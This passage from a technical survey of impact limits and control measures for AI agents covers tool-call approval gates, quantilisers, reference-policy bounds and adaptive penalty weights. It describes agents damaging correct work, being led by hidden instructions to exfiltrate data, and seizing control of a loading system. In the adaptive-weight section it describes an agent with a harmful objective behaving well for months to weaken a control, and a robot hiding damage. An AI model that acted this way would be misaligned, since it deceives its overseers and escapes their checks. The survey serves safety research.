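The gate reduced the share of runs with any damage to correct work, which the paper calls "over-correction", by about 72%. The written rule achieved almost as much, but it depends on the agent's cooperation, and these agents did damage by mistake. An agent with a harmful learned objective would have less reason to follow a rule, but the gate would still hold back the call.

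Every accusation in these tasks is false, so a gate that blocked all destructive calls would get a perfect damage score. The experiment doesn't measure how often the gate would prevent an agent from correcting a real mistake. POLAR's results at the shop suggest this could happen often.

### Teaching a model what its tools do

A designer could train the model itself to recognise dangerous calls, rather than check every call from outside. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried this in a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars and tasks. They labelled each tool according to whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change that somebody can correct later, or does something irreversible. They counted sending an email as irreversible because once the recipients have read it, nobody can undo that.

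A program replayed each agent's calls and checked three rules: get the user's confirmation before an irreversible call, read the relevant data before changing it, and don't repeat an action when that would create duplicates. Before training, Qwen3-4B (about four billion parameters) made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it broke none of the rules, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%. On harder tasks with unfamiliar requests and distracting tools, violations fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task.

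Small models can learn to be careful with tools they know, but the habit transferred only partly to an online shop whose tools had not appeared in training. The model had seen the tools' names, descriptions and parameters but not their effect labels, and it had learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular names. A robot that learns to avoid vases when its designer wanted low impact has the same problem. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions improved confirmation on unfamiliar tools only a little.

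Kovalenko and Redchych also trained the model to make specific bad actions, such as deleting something without asking, less likely. On unfamiliar tasks, this worked no better than the same amount of extra training on good examples. The result is consistent with *RLVP*'s advice to pair every penalty with credit for the right alternative, but one experiment with small models isn't enough to establish whether penalties in training are useful.

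### When a limit on actions also limits a goal

All these checks apply to tool calls rather than goals, so a check makes a goal unachievable only if every plan for that goal includes a call that the check blocks. For example, an agent that wants to publish a company's price list must send or post it, so a gate on outgoing messages is enough to stop the agent. But an agent that wants to find out what everyone in the company earns may only need to read files. POLAR doesn't check reading, and 333 of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's list are labeled R0.

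An agent can keep a goal even when a check blocks every plan for achieving it. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, agents whose actions had to pass a check accepted false blame in 23% of runs but damaged the work in only 12%.

One version of Waghmare and Sufi's system takes an agent's earlier actions into account. Once the agent has read data, any later call that could send data outside gets the label R4, unless it goes only to approved destinations. They tested this rule by replaying recorded runs in which hidden instructions had misled an agent. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks, and the rule would have required approval for all 29. A simpler gate that required approval for anything other than reading would have caught 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule produced 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler gate. The rule caught the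 other 11 harmful actions only because it counts visiting a web page as a possible way for data to leave. Because the agents weren't running during the replay, the test can't show what they would have done after a refusal.

Checking calls one at a time can leave a job half finished. Suppose an agent plans to take down an old price list, which it could put back, and then email the new one to customers, which it could not undo. A gate allows the first call and blocks the second, so customers have no price list. Scoring the whole plan first would have stopped the agent before it took down the old list.

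POLAR's formula can already do this, since it gives a sequence of calls the score of its lowest-scoring step. One irreversible call therefore reduces the whole plan's score to 0. But a plan with a thousand steps that each cause a small loss scores the same as a plan with one such step, so the formula doesn't account for small effects that add up. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between ways of undoing a plan, not to decide whether to allow it.

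The greater obstacle is that an agent often has no complete plan to score. It makes one tool call, reads the result and then decides what to do next. Kovalenko and Redchych's agents could instead write a short program of several calls, where later calls use the results of earlier ones. Each tool also came with a list of the data it reads and changes. Kovalenko and Redchych used the programs mainly to save time and computing, but a checker could use the programs and lists to score every call before the first one ran.

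That would still not score a subgoal, because "take control of the loading system" never appears as a tool call. A checker would evaluate a login, a change of settings and a new user account, each of which has many innocent uses. To penalise the subgoal, it would have to infer what the calls were for.

### Keeping effects inside a chosen domain

A designer could also limit the area in which an AI system can have effects, instead of judging its actions one by one. Mateusz Bagiński suggests this in *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025) as a fallback in case people neither slow down AI development nor learn to align arbitrarily powerful systems in time. A bounded AI could have large effects within its domain, such as drug research, as long as those effects obeyed certain constraints and did not spread outside. The designer would have to say how large the effects could become inside and outside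 the domain, and how reliably people could interrupt them. The system would count as bounded if those answers showed that using it would not cause unacceptable damage.

The limit works mainly by restricting the system's abilities. One of Bagiński's examples is a laboratory assistant that reads the literature, looks for possible drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It would be poor at modelling human psychology and would lack the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a conventional program would also approve each experiment before it ran. Limiting the assistant's abilities would restrict goals more directly than a gate on tool calls, because an assistant that can't model people well can't carry out a plan that depends on manipulating them, whatever objective it learned in training.

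The proposal depends on Bagiński's conjecture that some combinations of capabilities are strong enough to provide the main benefits of superintelligence but too weak to cause a catastrophe. His best example is AlphaFold, an AI system that has helped biological research and could not cause an existential catastrophe by itself. He also points to the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, one of which could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

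That second piece of evidence is weaker now, because in Mao and colleagues' tests the same general-purpose models managed simulated firewalls, bank payments and social media accounts. Designers who want a system with narrow abilities will probably have to limit them deliberately, which Bagiński thinks might still be possible.

Bagiński acknowledges that in many valuable domains, including medicine and safety-critical software, useful capabilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones. His own example is a programming agent that must be good at writing software but unable to introduce security holes on purpose. It is hard to see how anyone could build such an agent, because finding and repairing security holes requires knowing what they look like.

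The designer also has to understand the domain well enough to predict what could go wrong. Bagiński concludes that this rules out automating AI alignment research as a whole, which is the problem that motivated the approach, although a bounded system might handle parts of that research that people can check.

The boundary is another difficulty, because useful results have to cross it. A new drug eventually leaves the laboratory, just as the answer from Armstrong and Levinstein's boxed AI reached people who would act on it. Bagiński proposes extensive trials on animals and people as a safeguard, which would limit the harm from a bad drug but also delay the benefits.

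Finally, the capabilities that matter are those of the whole system, not just the model. Connecting a model to an email account or to software that lets it work for days can give it abilities it didn't have during testing. The designer would have to recheck the bounds after every such change.

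## What can be proved about a limit on impact

The bounds in Bagiński's proposal would depend on a designer's knowledge of one domain. Mathematical guarantees are more general, but each requires the designer to trust something. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein's bound of 1/μ covers only the impact that the AI estimates, so the designer must trust that estimate. Other results rely instead on a record of ordinary behaviour, a reward that is usually accurate, or a count of past harms.

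### Choosing at random from the best tenth

An agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan will pick a disastrous one if the designer's scoring overlooks the disaster. In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. She proposed an agent that optimises less thoroughly, called a quantiliser.

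A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under behaviour the designer trusts, such as that of human workers. It ranks the plans by value and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If a plan or a group of tied plans would take the total past q, the quantiliser defined in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) keeps only enough of their probability to reach q and divides it among them in proportion to the base distribution.

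This procedure can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the trusted behaviour. The table applies this to the warehouse robot, with invented probabilities for a human worker.

| Plan | Value | Impact | Worker's probability | Quantiliser's probability |
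|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Slow route, vase intact | 8 | 0.5 | 74.9% | 49% |
| Fast route, vase broken | 10 | 4 | 5% | 50% |
| Seize control of the loading system | 100 | 30 | 0.1% | 1% |

The worker's average impact is 0.60, so the quantiliser's average can be at most 6.0. The quantiliser's actual average is 2.5. A robot that maximised value would seize control every time, while the quantiliser does so once in a hundred jobs. But the quantiliser breaks the vase in half of its jobs, because this accident is already fairly common for the worker and the quantiliser makes it ten times as common.

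The proof doesn't refer to impact, so the cost could be broken vases, deaths or the damage done by a subagent, and nobody has to write it down or estimate it while the agent runs. The designer also doesn't have to trust any individual plan, as *Embedded Agency* points out. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, an apple chosen at random is very likely to be safe. But the designer has to know roughly how costly the base distribution is and decide how much risk to accept, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how anyone would do either.

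The guarantee also covers only one choice. If the robot has a 1% chance of seizing control on each job, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred jobs. Using a quantiliser for each step of a job is worse. Each step can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by ten, so ten steps could multiply it by ten billion. The designer can avoid this by having the robot choose between whole plans, but then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

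The base distribution matters as much as q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* considers quantilisers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. In the earlier example with four rooms behind two doors, a uniformly random choice of room favours the door with more rooms. If the base distribution already favours keeping options open, the bound gives no protection against that preference.

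Caution on this scale also limits what the agent can do. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 is comparable to an agent that draws ten plans from the base distribution and picks the best. That agent has the same tenfold bound, since it can pick a plan only if one of the ten draws produced it. If the trusted behaviour would cure a disease once in a million attempts, the quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million to find the cure reliably. The bound then allows a disaster that was equally rare to become certain. A quantiliser works well for goals that trusted behaviour achieves much more often than it causes disasters, which excludes most goals that people don't know how to achieve.

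### Staying close to a reference policy

The quantiliser's bound limits how much worse an agent can do than the base distribution, but it doesn't show that the agent will do better. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a condition under which it will. The paper treats the reward an agent optimises as a proxy for the true reward, which nobody can write down. The proxy only has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under a reference policy.

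In the traffic example, self-driving cars are rewarded for raising the average speed on a highway. Speed is a reasonable proxy under normal driving, when faster traffic means shorter commutes. But cars optimised for speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely and left the cars on the ramps stuck. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and commute time had never been tested under those conditions.

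Let r be the correlation under the reference policy. If both rewards are measured in their standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The gains are the new policy's improvements over the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time across situations. It is the ratio of the new policy's share of time in each situation to the reference policy's share, averaged over the new policy's time, minus 1.

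The proof splits the proxy score into r times the true score and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder averages zero, is uncorrelated with the true score and has a variance of 1 − r². The new policy can gain from the remainder only by spending more time where it is high. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps that gain at √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any proxy gain above the cap must come from a higher true score.

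The formula also shows how good a proxy has to be for a quantiliser. Suppose an agent makes a single choice and keeps the best fraction q. Everything it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, so χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the bound rules out a loss of true reward once the correlation reaches these values:

| Fraction kept | Average proxy gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
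| Best half | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| Best thousandth | 3.37 | 0.994 |

A more selective agent needs a more accurate proxy. With a correlation of 0.9, keeping the best tenth guarantees a true gain of about half a standard deviation, but keeping the best thousandth doesn't guarantee any gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty, using χ² as the impact estimate. They tested it in simulations that included traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin doses for people with diabetes. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

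| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks. It reduced performance only slightly in the traffic and insulin tasks but a lot in the pandemic task, where the agent's score stayed much closer to the reference policy's score than to the best score. As with Krakovna's gridworlds, these results are for the best penalty weight, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward.

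The insulin task also shows why a penalty should compare situations instead of individual actions. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a bound like theirs. Developers commonly train chatbots with a penalty on how far their replies drift from those of an earlier version. This penalty compares actions, which is equivalent to comparing situations for single replies but not for an agent that makes many tool calls.

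This kind of limit excludes goals that lead the agent into situations the reference policy rarely reaches. If the reference policy never seizes the loading system, χ² is infinite for any policy that sometimes does. But the penalty measures how unusual the agent's behaviour is, not how much it changes the world, so the agent incurs little penalty for breaking vases if the reference policy regularly breaks them.

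Rare disasters can invalidate the guarantee without anyone noticing. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward perfectly except in one situation in a million, where the reference policy meets a disaster that lowers the true reward by a million times its ordinary standard deviation. A designer who checks 10,000 situations has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster and measuring a correlation of 1. The actual correlation is about 0.001, too low for the bound to be useful, because the disaster accounts for nearly all the variance in the true reward.

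### How much information a safe objective needs

In March 2026, Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a designer who tried to avoid all this by writing a safe objective would have to put an enormous amount of information into it. Their result concerns objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

Performance is defined as catastrophic if the true reward falls below a threshold set between the rewards that two robots would earn. The first is controlled by an untrained network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent but optimises a random reward, so it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

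To stay above the threshold, a highly capable agent needs an objective that carries at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that an agent that knows its environment could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the outcome that is easiest to attain. D measures how much better the threshold is than what an agent with a random reward would achieve, so it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

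The division by p comes from the designer not knowing which outcomes are attainable in the environment. If only one outcome in a billion is attainable, the designer has to identify around a billion safe outcomes to have a good chance that one of them is attainable.

How discouraging this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a random reward would lead to 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. D is then about 4 bits, so with p at one in a billion the objective needs four billion bits, or a manageable half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues give much larger numbers as an illustration. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

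The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since anyone who dislikes one blackout probably dislikes the next. A second version of the theorem lets the designer group outcomes that have the same value, and p becomes the chance of attaining any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance might be just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

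Another assumption, which matters particularly for impact measures, is that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. A list of forbidden outcomes meets this assumption, but a penalty with an inaction baseline doesn't, because the baseline is whatever would happen in the actual environment if the agent did nothing. The agent gets information about acceptable outcomes from the environment, so the designer doesn't have to supply it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a penalty, though it doesn't show that the penalty is safe.

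Their more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is about agents with limited capability. The agent chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P, P₀)

P₀ is the uniform distribution over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and P₀. In this formula, λ multiplies the reward instead of the penalty, so a high λ means strong optimisation and a low λ means caution.

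As long as some of the policies in P₀ might be better than others, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which the agent does better than P₀, however few bits the designer can communicate. Marklund and colleagues prove this by constructing a proxy from a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. At λ = 0, the agent does exactly as well as P₀. As λ starts to rise, performance improves at a positive rate proportional to how much the true values of the policies in P₀ vary.

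The proof shows that a good setting exists but not how to find it. The improvement could be tiny, and the noise in the constructed proxy is unrelated to the true reward, which makes it easier to handle than the errors in a real objective. The theorem also gives a designer who keeps raising λ no way to tell at what value the improvement will stop and the result will become catastrophic.

If the proxy reward always lies between 0 and 1, the agent's formula can't make any policy more than e^λ times as likely as it was under P₀, which gives some protection. With λ = 2.3, that factor is about ten, the same as for a quantiliser with q = 0.1. Limiting optimisation in this way therefore has both the guarantee and the drawbacks of a quantiliser.

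### Adjusting λ after each loss

For an ordinary penalty weight, where a higher λ means more caution, a designer could let experience set the level. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, prove that a very simple rule keeps the average loss near a chosen target. In their notation a lower λ is the cautious side, so the signs below are reversed to fit a penalty weight:

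λ_next = λ + η · (loss − ε)

The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that somebody observes after each decision, ε is the target for its average, and η is the step size. If ε is 0.01 and η is 1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.99, and a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.01.

To derive the bound, add up all the changes over T decisions. The total change in λ must equal η times the total excess loss:

λ_end − λ_start = η · (total loss − εT)

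Rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ_end − λ_start) / (ηT)

The average loss can exceed the target by much only if λ ends up very high. But suppose there is some value λ_safe at which the agent stops causing losses. Once λ reaches it, only decisions without a loss follow until λ has dropped below it again. One update raises λ by at most η, so λ never exceeds λ_safe + η. Therefore

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ_safe − λ_start) / η + 1) / T

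Lekeufack and colleagues prove a slightly more general version for agents that need several steps to become safe, such as a robot that can't change direction at once. In that case the 1 becomes the number of steps.

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 10,000 decisions with a target of 1%, a step size of 1, a starting λ of 0 and a λ_safe of 20. The total loss is at most 100 + 20 + 1 = 121. The target allows 100, which is 1% of 10,000, and the other 21 bounds the extra loss while the robot learns how cautious to be.

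The bound requires no assumptions about how the world behaves. The robot could move to a new building every day, or an opponent could choose its situations to cause the most trouble, and the total would still be at most 121. The rule works even if the designer doesn't know λ_safe, but calculating the figure of 121 in advance requires it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the rule to its attainable-utility-style penalty. A safe λ exists there because a heavy enough penalty always makes the agent choose the baseline action, which the paper assumes is harmless.

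A total of 121 losses in 10,000 decisions may be acceptable if each loss is a broken vase, but even one is too many if it is an irreversible disaster. The rule learns only from losses, and it keeps lowering λ until another occurs. To bring the bound below a single loss, the designer would have to start λ above λ_safe, which means already knowing a safe value. Losses are also limited to a scale from 0 to 1. If the worst disaster counts as 1 and a broken vase as a billionth, a broken vase will hardly change λ.

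The average can also stay within its limit even when a serious failure occurs. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area in recorded footage of pedestrians, aiming to keep it at least two metres from the nearest person on average. With a step size of 50, the robot averaged 3.3 metres but collided with somebody. With step sizes of 100 or more, it had no collisions, though it still came within about 1.3 metres of people, and it reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds. A method that kept the robot out of every area where pedestrians might be took at least 24 seconds, and a planner with a fixed, very cautious setting never reached the goal.

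A long period without losses creates another risk. After 5,000 decisions, λ has fallen from 0 to −50, and the robot could then cause 71 losses in a row before λ reached 20. An agent with a harmful learned objective could behave well for months to get this opportunity. A floor of zero on λ reduces the possible run to 21 losses without weakening the bound, since the floor can only raise λ.

The guarantee is also limited to losses that somebody notices, because a robot that hides a broken vase gets the same update as one that leaves the vase alone. This is a familiar weakness of impact limits, but it may be less serious here because people can often recognise harm afterwards that they couldn't have described beforehand.

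### Ranking low impact above the task

All the penalties described so far let a large enough gain outweigh some impact. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi (2025) proposes ranking the agent's objectives instead of adding them up on one scale. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, keeping impact low, and finally doing the task. The impact measure is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe everything.

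In practice, Nayebi gives the objectives weights so far apart that no gain on a lower-ranked one can outweigh a loss on a higher-ranked one. This requires an upper limit on the task reward. If the warehouse robot's task is worth at most 100 and its plans differ in impact by at least 0.5, any weight above 200 on impact has the same effect as a strict ranking.

However, if impact and the task are the only considerations, a robot that ranks impact strictly above the task would do nothing. Doing nothing has the lowest impact, so the robot would never compare the values of its plans. For the robot to do useful work, the designer has to treat small differences in impact as ties. If every impact of 1 or less counts as zero, the slow route ties with doing nothing, and the robot takes the slow route because it has a higher value.

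This is the impact budget again, and it fails in the same way if the robot underestimates the impact of seizing control.

Nayebi allows for some errors of that kind. He proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation for an agent that has learned each objective with a small average squared error and plans almost optimally. But the average can be small even if the error is large in a rare situation. With an average squared error of 0.0001, the estimate could still be wrong by 10 units in a situation that comes up one time in a million. A takeover would probably be one of these rare situations, because it would seldom occur in training.

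He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent will ever break the rules after an attacker has modified it. The proof is based on the halting problem, which no program can solve because none can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. The question can be decided for a fixed number of steps, so a safety certificate could cover only that period.

### Neutral, safe and useful

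Shah has argued informally that it is hard for an impact measure to be neutral about human values and prevent catastrophes while still leaving the agent able to do something useful.

The requirements conflict because good and bad changes can be the same size. Suppose one AI releases a drug that ends an epidemic, another releases a virus that starts one, and each changes the lives of a billion people. A measure that ignores what people want has little basis for treating the two differently. If it treats them the same, it must either allow the virus or forbid the drug. To allow only the drug, the designer has to put some human values into the measure.

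This argument isn't an impossibility proof, because catastrophes might share some feature that a designer could measure without knowing what people value. Turner replies that they do. If catastrophes come from agents taking power, as his convergence conjecture claims, a measure of the agent's own power could be neutral and still prevent them. A company that publishes the formula for its drug ends the epidemic without gaining control over anyone. People keep the ability to pursue whatever they value, so the measure doesn't have to include a list of their values.

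The reply depends on the conjecture, but a catastrophe like Krakovna's escaped virus gives nobody power. Turner's position is also easier to defend if "useful" means able to do a good deal of ordinary work than if it includes ambitious projects that require power.

None of the other guarantees is neutral about values. A quantiliser's values come from the people whose behaviour it samples, those in Laidlaw's bound come from a proxy that tracks what people want, and those in the conformal rule come from whoever records the losses. Armstrong and Levinstein's bound comes closest to neutrality, but they worried that no μ would be both safe and useful.

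In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind (2025) also decided against this family of methods on grounds of usefulness, judging that limiting optimisation across the board would reduce performance too much. The paper's contributors include Shah, Turner and Krakovna, who know impact measures well. However, the loss in performance varies by task. In the simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues, staying near the reference policy gave up very little in the insulin task but most of the possible improvement in the pandemic task. The judgement is most convincing for a company whose systems have to compete on performance, and less so for a designer who needs a safe system for one modest job.

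David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, deliberately gives up neutrality but hopes to need only a few values. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposes the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It supposes that people can find a set of features of the world's future that they can understand, each scored at zero or below, and that humanity will very probably survive if all the features stay near zero. It also supposes that technology within scientific reach could keep them there.

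Such features might include the number of people killed by engineered diseases, counted as a negative number. Dalrymple wants a few features that people care about very much, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein wanted millions of varied questions. Unlike an impact estimate, his features have no baseline of inaction. If a disease would kill millions without the AI, the AI can't keep the feature near zero by doing nothing.

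The hypothesis conflicts with the pessimistic reading of Marklund and colleagues' theorem, since a short list of features contains few bits. In the version of the theorem that groups outcomes, the futures in which all the features are near zero can form one group. If a capable agent can almost always reach that group, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires very little information. If the agent can reach it only by luck, p is small and a short list won't be enough. So the disagreement is mainly about whether there is a region of safe futures that people can describe briefly and an agent can reach from almost anywhere, which neither the theorem nor the hypothesis settles.
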